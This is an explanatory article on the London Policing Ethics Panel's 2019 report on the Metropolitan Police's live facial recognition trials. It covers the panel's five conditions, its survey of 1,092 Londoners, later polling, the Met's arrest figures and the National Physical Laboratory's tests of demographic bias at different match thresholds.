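# The London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 final report on live facial recognition and its survey of Londoners

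## The panel, the police trials and the verdict of May 2019

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in near real time, with a list of wanted faces. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices Greater London outside the City of London, trialled it ten times between August 2016 and February 2019. On 29 May 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises City Hall on the ethics of policing, published its final report on those trials. The panel had worked on the subject for more than a year and surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners. It set five conditions for any further use of LFR but did not call for a ban.

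### How live facial recognition works

A deployment starts with a watchlist, the set of facial images that officers load into the system for that deployment. Detective Inspector Nigel Nelson described each stage of the Met's procedure in the *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018), which the force prepared during the trials. Officers took most of the images from the custody database, which holds photographs of people in police detention, and reviewed the list no more than two days before the event. They set up between two and eight cameras at a pinch point, where people walk towards the lens in a narrow stream. The cameras fed a closed system and had no link to the city's existing CCTV.

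The software finds each face in the picture, adjusts it to a front-facing view and reduces it to a template, a record of the relative position, size and shape of the features. It compares the template with the watchlist and scores the similarity. If a score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert. The same rule applies to the Met's retrospective searches, in which officers compare a still from, say, a doorbell camera with custody images, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts (alerts for someone who is not the person on the watchlist) but misses more wanted people. During the trials a technical expert stood by to adjust the settings.

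An alert indicates only a possible match. The watchlist image and the live image appear side by side on a monitor in the control room and on officers' handheld devices. The live image includes the person's upper body and clothing so that officers can find them in a crowd. An officer compares the two images, and if the match looks credible, colleagues on the street stop the person and confirm their identity by talking to them and checking police databases.

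The system discards faces that produce no alert as soon as it has compared them. In the trials, when a face did produce an alert, the Met kept it for 30 days to analyse the system's performance and answer complaints, or for longer if a prosecution followed. Even when the system discards a face, it has already made a biometric template of it. Fussey and Murray (2023) argue in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* that this engages the right to privacy of everyone in the camera's view.

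### Ten trials, nine of them in London

The Met began its trials at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London. According to The Register's *Notting Hill Carnival spycams* (2016), this was only the second time that British police had openly tried LFR, after Leicestershire Police used it at the Download music festival in 2015. The Met invited Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex to study the last six of its ten trials. Their main account, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), lists all ten and gives the dates below.

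| Date | Place |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2016 | Notting Hill Carnival |
| 27–28 August 2017 | Notting Hill Carnival |
| 12 November 2017 | Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall |
| 13–14 June 2018 | Port of Hull docks, with Humberside Police |
| 28 June 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) |
| 26 July 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) |
| 17 December 2018 | Soho (Cambridge Circus and Leicester Square) |
| 18 December 2018 | Soho (Leicester Square) |
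| 31 January 2019 | Romford town centre |
| 14 February 2019 | Romford town centre |

City Hall and the Met both later described the ten trials as "across London", although they included Hull, in the north of England. FSMatters' *The Met trials live facial recognition* reports that after the sixth trial, the Met told the public it was considering football matches, music festivals and transport hubs for the remaining four and would evaluate the results at the end of 2018. All four took place in Soho and Romford instead, and the last two were in 2019.

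"Trial" is a slightly misleading word for these events. The Met did use them to test the technology, and had staff volunteers walk past the cameras to see whether the system would miss them. But most of the people on the watchlists were real suspects, most of the people scanned were members of the public, and an alert could end in an arrest. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, legal scholars whose comparative study is the subject of Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, call the label "seriously questionable" for that reason. In reply, the Met conceded that its early operational testing "was limited" and pointed to the independent testing it had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory.

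The watchlists ranged from 42 images to more than 2,400, according to the software's supplier, NEC Software Solutions. Fussey and Murray found no direct relationship between the length of a list and the number of alerts in the six trials they watched. The grounds for putting someone on a list were broad at first. In July 2018 Nelson named four uses for LFR: finding people wanted by the police or the courts, finding people who might harm themselves or others, supporting work on a local crime problem (which could include looking for people ordered to stay out of an area), and finding missing or vulnerable people.

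Officers relied on the "wanted" category in all six trials that the Essex researchers saw. It covered people wanted by a court and people the police only wanted to question, for a range of offences. The Met tightened the criteria from December 2018. According to a Met statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the force listed only people wanted by the police and the courts for violence-related offences in the final trials. Fussey and Murray still thought the criteria ambiguous, and they found that some entries were out of date. Sometimes the system flagged someone over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested the person for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the list.

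### From a request to halt to a request for advice

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, had been uneasy about LFR since 2017. Its GLA Oversight Committee took evidence from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that September and had raised the group's concerns in a letter by November, according to Big Brother Watch's *Our recommendations to TfL and concerns about Facial Recognition* (2017). In February 2018 the committee asked the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, to suspend the Met's use of LFR until a proper legal framework existed and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met, had properly consulted the public. In the London Assembly's *Statement from Len Duvall AM on facial recognition technology* (2018), Duvall, the committee's chair, complained that the Met had been running trials "without the public really knowing about it".

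In a reply dated 5 March, Khan said the ethics panel would look at the technology. He added that the Met was working on a public engagement strategy and would set up a governance board, according to Biometric Update's *London Policing Ethics Panel to review use of facial recognition*. Duvall welcomed the referral as "good news", though it was much less than the committee had asked for, and the trials continued. The committee's request may not have prompted the inquiry, because City Hall described the panel's work up to July 2018 as a six-month investigation, which would put its start around January.

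The Mayor had set up the panel to give ethical advice on policing matters that might affect public confidence. Suzanne Shale chaired it. The other members were Deborah Bowman, a professor of bioethics and clinical ethics at St George's, University of London; Priya Singh, an executive with a background in medicine and legal services; and Leif Wenar, who held the chair of philosophy and law at King's College London. City Hall's short biographies of these three don't mention any service in the police.

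The panel had no power to stop a deployment. It made its recommendations to the Mayor, who has strategic oversight of the Met, as MayorWatch's *Met's use of facial recognition technology to be reviewed* explains. The specialist regulators had little more power. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner told Fussey and Murray that he could not impose sanctions under his code of practice, the only one covering facial recognition. The Biometrics Commissioner's office told them that monitoring LFR was outside its statutory remit, although the Met had publicly named the commissioner as one of the regulators of LFR.

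### The interim report of July 2018

The panel published its first findings on 20 July 2018. It found the legal basis for LFR unclear and recommended that the Met publish its own view of the law before any further trial, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018). The panel also said the Met should make information about the trials quick to find on its website, and explain what questions the trials were meant to answer and why the public had to take part. The Met should choose sites in a way that minimised any perception of bias against particular communities, and make clear that officers would not treat a refusal to be scanned as suspicious. As a condition of continuing, it should explain how it would decide where and when to use LFR in future, and how it would involve Londoners in those decisions.

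The panel made a more basic criticism in its interim report, which Fussey and Murray quote at length. If the main purpose was to learn how well the software could pick faces out of a crowd, the Met could in principle have done so in a simulation with people who had agreed to take part, and it should have exhausted that option before turning to the public at large. The panel considered what the Met had learned valuable, but said it "has been bought at the price of some public disquiet". The Met ran a trial with only volunteers on the watchlist in April 2019, after all ten public trials. Members of its evaluation team told the researchers that the exercise held limited lessons for policing, because results from such an artificial setting were hard to apply to the street. That is a fair point about the value of simulation, but it does not explain why the Met ran the simulation last.

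The Met accepted the recommendations at once. Commander Ivan Balhatchet, who led the trials, said that the force had already carried out several of them and would complete the rest by the end of July. Its statement of the law, *Live Facial Recognition, (LFR) MPS Legal Mandate* (Galopin and Nelson, 2018), is dated 23 July, three days after the interim report. Galopin and Nelson base the use of LFR chiefly on the common-law duties of the police to protect life and property, preserve order, prevent offences and bring offenders to justice. They set these duties alongside human rights and data protection law, and argue that LFR intrudes less than older ways of tracing people, such as visiting the homes of their families and associates. They also describe a new consultative group, a website and leaflets for passers-by.

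The Met gave the panel its view of the law, as the panel had asked, but that view was open to question. Fussey and Murray found no law that explicitly authorised LFR, and objected that such broadly framed duties leave people unable to foresee when the police will use it. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful.

Shale had said the panel wanted its key recommendations addressed before any further trials. But the Met used its cameras in Stratford again on 26 July, six days after the interim report and before its own deadline for finishing the list.

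By May 2019 City Hall was satisfied that the Met had acted on the recommendations. The force had put information about the trials online, told Londoners what the software was for, and let the panel observe later trials and comment on them. However, the Essex researchers found that the Met's notices were clear about where and when a trial was taking place but less clear about its purpose and whom the police were looking for. Avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the road or, at one extreme, taking an 18-minute detour. Officers also sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious, which the panel had asked the Met to rule out. The researchers' summary does not date those incidents, but five of the six trials they watched came after the interim report.

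### The final report

The panel gave qualified support to the use of live facial recognition (LFR). It wrote that there were "important ethical issues to be addressed", but that these "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), the panel said the Met should "proceed with caution" and have internal governance strong enough to justify every deployment. *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias* (Walawalkar, 2019) quotes the panel's further caveat that any policing benefits "should nevertheless not be gained at the expense of valued liberties". The panel also recommended that the Met hold no more trials until it had fully reviewed two independent technical evaluations and was confident that it could meet the conditions. It supplied a framework of 14 questions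 for future trials of any new technology.

City Hall published the five conditions in this order:

1. The overall benefits to public safety are great enough to outweigh any potential public distrust in the technology.
2. There is evidence that LFR "will not generate gender or racial bias" in the work of the police.
3. Each deployment goes through assessment and authorisation, to check that it is "both necessary and proportionate" for a particular policing purpose.
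4. Operators have training in the risks of using the software and "understand they are accountable".
5. The Met and MOPAC both develop strict guidelines, so that deployments balance the benefits of the technology with "the potential intrusion on the public".

The Met's statement of the same day listed the five conditions in the same words as City Hall's, except that it called itself "the MPS", but the sentences introducing the two lists differ. In City Hall's version, the police should use LFR *only if* they can meet the conditions, which leaves open the possibility of refusal even if they do. In the Met's version, which Parikiaki reprinted, the panel would support further use *providing* the conditions are met, so meeting all five is enough. Shale described them more loosely, as "five steps that should be taken" to protect the relationship between police and public.

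Sophie Linden, the deputy mayor for policing, promised to work with the Met to address the recommendations "before further deployment". Liberty, a human rights group, was then backing a court challenge to South Wales Police's use of LFR. Its lawyer Megan Goulding said the panel had rightly recognised several of the group's concerns, and that the technology had "no place on our streets". The Met welcomed the report and said it would consider it carefully before deciding whether to use LFR again.

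## What the survey asked Londoners and what they answered

The panel commissioned a survey of Londoners before it issued its interim report in July 2018. According to the Mayor of London's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*, the survey covered facial recognition and other police technologies, and City Hall expected to publish the findings later that year. The findings did not come out until the final report in 2019.

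### The sample and its margin of error

The sample was 1,092 Londoners, according to University College London's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). City Hall described the sample as weighted, meaning some people's answers counted for more than others' so that the mix of respondents resembled the population.

In the survey's headline result, 57% of respondents found police use of LFR acceptable. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,092 respondents, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, so the true share probably lay between 54% and 60%.

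The margin of error is much wider for groups within the sample. An age band or ethnic group that made up 12% of respondents would contain about 130 people, which gives a margin of up to 8.6 points. If half of them objected to LFR, the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 59%. The group's answer would have to differ from everyone else's by more than about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and two groups of 130 would have to differ from each other by about 12 points. The survey is therefore good evidence that young or Black Londoners think differently from others only if the difference is large.

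These calculations assume that the researchers picked people at random, and weighting usually widens the margins a little. They also leave out errors from question wording, which in this survey could move the answer by far more than 3 points.

### Support depended on the offence

Support rose from 57% to about 83% when the panel asked about using LFR to search for serious offenders, according to the Mayor of London's release. Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues (2021) cite the panel's fuller breakdown in *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*. Support was 81% to 83% for serious crimes, depending on the nature of the threat, but fell to 55% for minor crimes and below 50% for nuisance behaviour.

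At least a quarter of respondents supported LFR for finding serious offenders but did not call police use of it acceptable when no purpose was given. At least three in ten supported it for serious crimes but not for nuisance behaviour. Counting these people as either supporters or opponents of LFR would be misleading, because their answer depends on whom the police are looking for.

Part of the explanation is that many respondents seem to have decided that catching a minor offender isn't worth the intrusion. A camera used to find a murder suspect makes templates of just as many passers-by as one used to find someone who has been a nuisance in a shopping street.

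The wording also draws attention to the people the police are looking for and away from everyone else who is scanned. *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2022), a University of Lincoln policy brief on research by Ritchie and colleagues, reports that 89% of people surveyed agreed with the police using the technology to search for people who had committed a crime, but only 30% agreed with searching for people whether or not they had committed one. In a live deployment the police do something of both, because they look for a few wanted people by scanning everybody who walks past. A question that mentions only the wanted people will get a more favourable answer than one that mentions only the crowd.

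If the panel used City Hall's phrase "serious offenders" in its question, it also encouraged respondents to assume that the people on the watchlists were guilty. The Met's watchlists were broader, and included some people whom officers only wanted to question. So the 83% is a fair measure of support for a narrow use of LFR, but it doesn't show that Londoners approved of the trials as the Met ran them. The 57% may be closer to the level of support for those trials, although respondents had to imagine the purpose. It is nearly the same as the figure for minor crimes, possibly because people who aren't told a purpose think of everyday policing.

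Half of the respondents thought LFR would make them feel safer, and more than a third raised concerns about their privacy. The Met said in its response, which Parikiaki reprinted, that the safety question was about an event where the police were using LFR. It also accepted that views varied between communities.

### Trust in the police and concern about privacy

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, used the panel's data to examine what separates people who accept LFR from people who reject it. They compared several possible predictors, including concern about privacy, concern about crime, trust in the police and belief that the police are legitimate. Trust here means expecting the police to do the right thing and use their power appropriately. People who see the police as legitimate go a little further and accept that the police have a right to decide what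 is appropriate.

Concern about privacy was the strongest predictor of whether people accepted LFR. Those who thought the police would use it to intrude into their lives tended to reject it. But trust in the police, and especially belief in their legitimacy, appeared to weaken that effect. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford wrote that these beliefs "allay or possibly circumvent" concerns about privacy. Someone who thinks well of the police may worry less about being scanned, or may worry just as much and accept LFR anyway.

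Judgements about the police also predicted acceptance much better than concern about crime did. Yesberg and her co-authors took this to mean that trust in the people using the technology matters more than the ends it serves. This is compatible with the jump from 57% to 83%, which came entirely from naming a serious crime as the purpose. That jump was in support across the whole sample, while the reanalysis explains why some Londoners were more accepting than others. A person's general worry about crime also differs from the purpose of a particular deployment.

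A survey taken at one moment can't establish whether trust in the police or acceptance of LFR came first. People may accept LFR because they trust the police, or they may have lost trust in the police partly because of surveillance like LFR. An earlier bad experience could also have caused both distrust and opposition to LFR. The researchers found that bad encounters with individual officers damaged trust and legitimacy far more than good encounters improved them. A credible LFR alert leads to an encounter with an officer, so if officers handle these stops badly, especially when the software has matched the wrong person, they could reduce the trust that acceptance of LFR seems to depend on.

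Privacy also mattered in a study for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, where the strongest predictors of discomfort with police facial recognition were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police over-reliance on the technology.

### Later surveys

The panel recommended reviewing public views after LFR had been deployed. Several organisations have since asked the public about LFR, but mostly with different questions and samples.

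The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) gives the most detailed account of its methods. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025. It selected them at random from an existing panel recruited from a sample of addresses, and 40% of those invited took part. It recruited extra respondents from ethnic minority groups and then weighted the results. The weighted sample was as precise as a simple random sample of 2,706 people, with a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points. But the survey included only 207 Black respondents, for whom the margin is about 7 points before weighting.

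The Home Office found that 64% supported facial recognition in policing, 11% opposed it and the rest took neither side. Black respondents and people aged 16 to 34 were significantly more likely to be opposed. Support again rose with trust in the police, from 30% among people who did not trust them at all to 46% among those who did not trust them very much and 81% among those who trusted them completely. Bradford and colleagues had found the same pattern in a smaller London sample, and neither result establishes cause and effect.

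For LFR itself, the Home Office described a police van scanning passers-by, a potential match with a suspect, and an officer who reviews the match and approaches the person. It found that 88% of respondents thought this at least sometimes acceptable. The scenario gave them more detail than a bare question about police use would have, including that the camera scans people as they pass. But the 88% could include people who would accept LFR only at an airport, and respondents were less willing to accept it around residential streets than in higher-risk places such as airports.

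The form of a question can strongly affect answers about safety. Half of the panel's respondents thought LFR would make them feel safer. When the Home Office offered a list of possible benefits, only 23% selected feeling personally safer, while 75% selected making it easier to catch criminals. People may believe the technology works without feeling safer themselves.

In London, the Public Attitude Survey for the last quarter of 2022, published on City Hall's public data site, the London Datastore, found 80% support for using LFR to identify serious criminals and 82% for using it to find people wanted by the courts. Support for using it to identify serious criminals was 5 points below average among Black Londoners, 8 points below among people of mixed ethnicity and 7 points above among Asian Londoners, but none of these groups had a majority against LFR.

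In a 2026 Opinium poll, 70% of people in Greater London supported LFR and 72% wanted a say in the matter, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*. Two-thirds feared errors, 62% worried about image storage and half saw a risk of racial bias. Across Britain, more than three in five feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them, GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026) reports. Many supporters of LFR must therefore also have serious worries about it. Similarly, in an earlier British survey that Ritchie and colleagues describe, 70% supported police use of facial recognition, while 55% wanted the government to limit it.

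*A safer city through technology?* (2026), by the Police Foundation, a think tank, helps to explain why people hold both views. The think tank found that Londoners sympathised with an overstretched police force and mostly supported technology that made officers' jobs easier. They were more comfortable with CCTV, drones and number-plate cameras than with LFR, which they understood less well. The Police Foundation's *New research* (2026) reports that participants in three London focus groups in June 2026 wanted the police to show that a technology was effective, proportionate and accountable. When asked about police use of AI "generally", more Londoners were opposed than in favour.

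| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, published 2019 | 1,092 Londoners | Police use of LFR | 57% acceptable |
| The panel, published 2019 | 1,092 Londoners | LFR to find serious offenders | About 83% support |
| London Datastore, late 2022 | Londoners | LFR to identify serious criminals | 80% support |
| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people in England and Wales | Facial recognition in policing | 64% support |
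| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people in England and Wales | LFR van looking for suspects | 88% at least sometimes acceptable |
| Opinium in EC1 Echo, 2026 | People in Greater London | LFR | 70% support |
| Police Foundation, 2026 | Londoners | Police use of AI "generally" | 40% oppose |

The surveys in the table differ too much in their questions and samples to show that support in London rose from 57% to 70%. The best evidence on change comes from asking the same question repeatedly, and the Public Attitude Survey's results in late 2022 were broadly in line with its earlier ones. Opinion may have shifted more recently. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a news story about an 8% rise in scepticism among Londoners over the previous year. That could mean 8 percentage points or a much smaller change, and Big Brother Watch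 campaigns against LFR.

Liberty, which also opposes the technology, took part in a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults in June 2025. The survey's questions, described in King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, covered whom the police should put on watchlists, which safeguards people wanted and what might change their minds. Many respondents did not know how little regulation there was. This is a problem for all of these polls, since some people may approve of LFR because they assume strict rules already govern it.

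### Would people stay away?

Approval of LFR does not reliably show whether it changes what people do, because someone may accept the police scanning a crowd and still prefer not to be in it. Fussey and Murray call this a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawfully exercising their democratic rights because they fear the consequences. It could affect freedom of expression, assembly and religion. Fussey and Murray acknowledge that researchers disagree about its extent. They cite two empirical studies, by Jon Penney and Elizabeth Stoycheff, but these studies concern Wikipedia and Facebook and only indirectly support a claim about cameras in the street.

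City Hall gave no figure for this deterrent effect when it announced the panel's survey results, but some later polling addresses it. In a round-up of past surveys for UnHerd (2026), columnist Timandra Harkness writes that around a third of people said they would be unlikely to attend a protest or picket line if LFR were in use. A slight majority said that LFR in their local high street would make them feel safer. LFR could reassure shoppers and also deter protesters, and an average across the whole population would hide the deterrent effect.

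A third of people said they would be unlikely to attend, but that doesn't mean LFR would deter a third of protesters, because many people would be unlikely to join a picket line anyway. To isolate the effect of the cameras, a pollster would have to ask about the same event with and without LFR and compare the answers of people who might otherwise go. Even then, the answers would be predictions. Some people may say they would stay at home simply to register disapproval, and others may expect to attend but change their minds when they see a police van.

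The cameras can also deter only people who know about them. In the Home Office survey, only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about facial recognition in policing. Of those aware of it at all, 11% had seen or heard of the police using it in their own area.

The limited evidence of what people actually do mostly shows them hiding their faces. Computer Weekly's *Met Police could deploy facial recognition against protesters* reports that when South Wales Police used LFR at two football matches between Cardiff City and Swansea City, many fans came wearing masks and carrying banners against it. In Hong Kong, activists widely adopted masks when police used facial recognition to identify protesters. During one of the Met's Romford trials, officers told a man to remove his face covering and then fined him £90 for swearing at one of them. People who stayed at home because of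 the cameras are much harder to count than those who objected but still turned up.

Kevin Blowe of the Network for Police Monitoring, a campaign group, predicted in 2020 that people would be much less likely to attend a demonstration if they knew the police were scanning it but not whether they were on the watchlist. He also expected some protesters to cover their faces and attract more police suspicion as a result. Both predictions are plausible, and the fine in Romford gives the second some support, but the first is harder to test.

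Police first used LFR at a London protest on 16 May 2026, at an anti-immigration demonstration, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Turnout on one day can't show whether LFR keeps people away, because weather, publicity and fear of violence also affect attendance. A useful test would compare many similar events, some with LFR announced in advance and some without. It would also need to record who came, since total attendance could fall only slightly even if it fell sharply among the groups that trust the police least.

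## The conditions on public benefit and on gender and racial bias

Under the panel's first condition, the benefit to public safety must be "great enough to outweigh" public distrust. The Mayor of London's release on the final report doesn't define a benefit, set a minimum or give a method for weighing the benefit against the distrust, which left the Met free to choose what to count.

The Met mostly counts arrests, which are easy to record but only an indirect measure of public safety. Convictions are a closer measure, and prevented crimes are closer still, but nobody can observe a prevented crime directly. Surveys measure distrust as a percentage of respondents, and there is no obvious way to weigh that percentage against a number of arrests.

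One way around this is to treat distrust itself as a harm to public safety. People who distrust the police may be less willing to report crimes or give evidence, and researchers could try to estimate how many crimes go unsolved as a result. A cruder way is to set two limits in advance, perhaps a minimum number of extra arrests per officer-hour and a maximum fall in trust, and to stop if the results breach either.

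The word "overall" in the condition is also a problem, because benefits spread across London could outweigh distrust concentrated in a few groups. According to Zoë Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), the panel found that young people and Londoners of Asian, Black or mixed ethnicity were much more reluctant to attend events with LFR. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the Met to stop using LFR immediately.

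### What the arrest figures leave out

The Met's first annual report on LFR covers the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than 3 million faces in that period and made 962 arrests, and that over a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives the grounds for arrest: 549 people were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met and 85 had breached conditions. These total 981, so some people presumably fall into two groups.

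The Met then tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. It mounted them on lamp posts and other street furniture at either end of North End, a pedestrianised road in the town centre, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes.

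That is about seven arrests per operation, compared with just under five across London in 2025 by Garbett's figures (1,130 arrests in 231 deployments). The difference is smaller per person. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, or roughly 2,700 for each arrest, compared with about 3,100 faces per arrest in the annual report's figures. Much of the difference in arrests per operation may therefore come from Croydon's busier streets or longer operations.

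Neither set of figures shows how many arrests the Met would have made without LFR. Officers would have caught some of these people anyway, since the police already knew who they were. The officers at the cameras would also have made arrests on other duties. To measure what LFR adds, the Met would need to send equal numbers of officers to similar places, some with LFR and some without, and compare the arrests and the crime that followed. The Met also credited the Croydon pilot with a drop in crime, but without a comparison area, the drop could be due to the extra officers or to a wider trend.

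The Met argues that LFR makes officers more productive in high-crime areas and finds people who would otherwise stay at large. Its best evidence comes from individual cases. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, an alert led officers to a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In Lewisham, officers stopped a registered sex offender after an alert and found him using a private browser that hid his search history, which a court had forbidden him to do. He went to prison for 20 months. It seems very unlikely that ordinary policing was about to catch the first man, so LFR clearly adds something, but these cases don't show how much it adds across 962 arrests.

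Garbett cites a less flattering example from the Met's own publicity, a 36-year-old woman wanted for missing a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15. Garbett also points out that theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, and that the annual report lists no arrests for terrorism. Officers told her that the watchlists currently include no missing people. In 2023 the Mayor had named suspected terrorists and vulnerable people among those LFR could help to find.

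Her strongest criticism concerns cost. The Met put its spending on software and hardware at about £500,000 in 2023, but it has refused to disclose how many officers a deployment takes, and nobody submitted a business case. The Mayor told Garbett that LFR supports wider operations and is not "a standalone tactic", so the Met does not collate its costs separately. That reasoning would also count against crediting LFR with every arrest made at those operations.

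Garbett also counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 and then let go without further action. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The annual report's totals broadly support this, because 1,115 of the 2,077 alerts (54%) did not end in an arrest. But only ten of those alerts were false, and many of the rest could involve people who were on the watchlist because of court conditions and whom officers found to be complying. Such a check may protect the public, or it may intrude on someone who has done nothing new, and the benefit condition does not specify which way to count it.

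The London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM live facial recognition consultation response* reproduces a letter to Garbett from Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing. Comer-Schwartz was satisfied with the Met's policies and internal governance, but she gave no costs and no estimate of what LFR adds. In a December 2025 answer that Garbett quotes, the Mayor had said that the panel had recently assessed the Met against five ethical conditions, but he did not say whether the Met had met them. Judging by the public figures, LFR produces real benefits, but the Met has not shown that they are large enough to satisfy the first condition.

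### Any bias, or only unacceptable bias?

The second condition requires evidence that LFR "will not generate gender or racial bias in policing operations". Under City Hall's wording, the Met fails if LFR treats groups differently at all, however few people are affected. The condition would be much easier to meet if it ruled out only *unacceptable* bias, because the Met could then admit to a small difference and argue that it did little harm. Somebody would have to decide how much bias was acceptable.

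The wording also puts the burden of proof on the police, so a test too small to detect bias does not satisfy the condition by finding none. The phrase "policing operations" covers more than software, since bias could also enter through the watchlist, the choice of site or an officer's decision to stop someone.

### Why the error rates are so far apart

In 2019 Big Brother Watch published figures showing that 96% of the Met's matches in eight deployments were of the wrong person, as Walawalkar reported. The Met's senior technologist, Johanna Morley, said that the system raised a false alert for only one in 1,000 faces, according to DIGIT. Both figures can be right because Big Brother Watch divided false alerts by all alerts, while Morley divided them by all the faces scanned.

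Suppose that *N* people who are not on the watchlist walk past the cameras, along with *w* people who are. If the system wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the first group and correctly flags a proportion *t* of the second, then

false share of alerts = *fN* / (*fN* + *tw*)

If *f* is 0.1% and *t* is 72%, which is roughly how the system performed in the trials, a crowd of 10,000 produces ten false alerts. With one wanted person in the crowd, the expected number of genuine alerts is 0.72, so 93% of alerts are false. With 50 wanted people, the expected number is 36 and the false share drops to 22%, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

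Real deployments show the same effect. Big Brother Watch cites the Oxford Circus deployment in February 2020, which the table shows alongside the Met's results for 2024–25.

| | Oxford Circus, February 2020 | All deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 8,600 | More than 3 million |
| Genuine alerts | 1 | 2,067 |
| False alerts | 7 | 10 |
| False share of alerts | 87.5% | 0.5% |
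| False alerts per face | About 1 in 1,200 | About 1 in 300,000 |

The rate of false alerts per face scanned is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a passer-by. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which also matters more to the person about to be stopped. During the trials, the Met preferred the rate per face, which made the system look reliable when most alerts were wrong. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Essex researchers counted only eight correct matches out of 42.

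That criticism no longer fits the Met's results, which are now good on either measure, partly because the software has improved. The Met has also made its watchlists longer, which lets the system correctly flag more people in a crowd but raises the risk of false alerts.

### Testing the software for bias

Even when the overall error rate is low, the errors can fall mostly on one group. The Met's evaluation of its trials, published in 2020, did little to show whether this was happening. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* describes an academic audit that found the Met had released some demographic data but had not recorded the ethnicity or sex of the people it stopped, searched or arrested because of LFR. The force had evaluated racial and gender bias internally, but the auditors found no published version.

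The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran a much better test in 2022 for the Met and South Wales Police. Mansfield (2023) describes it in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The laboratory sent 405 people, mostly film extras and some police cadets, through the crowds at five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times and had a badge scanned on each pass. The laboratory later used the software to compare the video with about 178,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women of Asian, Black and White ethnicity. This list was far longer than a real watchlist so that the software would make enough mistakes to study.

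Results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.60, the software's default, the system found 89% of the volunteers when their photographs were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. At 0.64 it made no false matches, even against the full 178,000 photographs, but it found only 79% of the volunteers. At 0.56 it found 94% but made many more false matches.

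The table gives the results by sex and ethnicity. Mansfield estimated the false-alert rates for a 10,000-image watchlist with the same demographic mix as the Met's arrests, using searches with still photographs.

| Group | Volunteers found at 0.60 | False alerts at 0.60 | False alerts at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Asian men | 90% | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
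| Black women | 83% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 |
| Black men | 90% | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| White women | 89% | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| White men | 88% | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and recommended that the police stay in that range where possible. Below 0.60, false matches disproportionately affected Black people. At 0.56, the live video produced false matches for 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the passes.

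In this test, the system counted as "equitable" if the groups' results were identical, if the difference between them was not statistically significant, or if the difference was too small to matter in practice. This standard is closer to a ban on unacceptable bias than to City Hall's ban on any bias.

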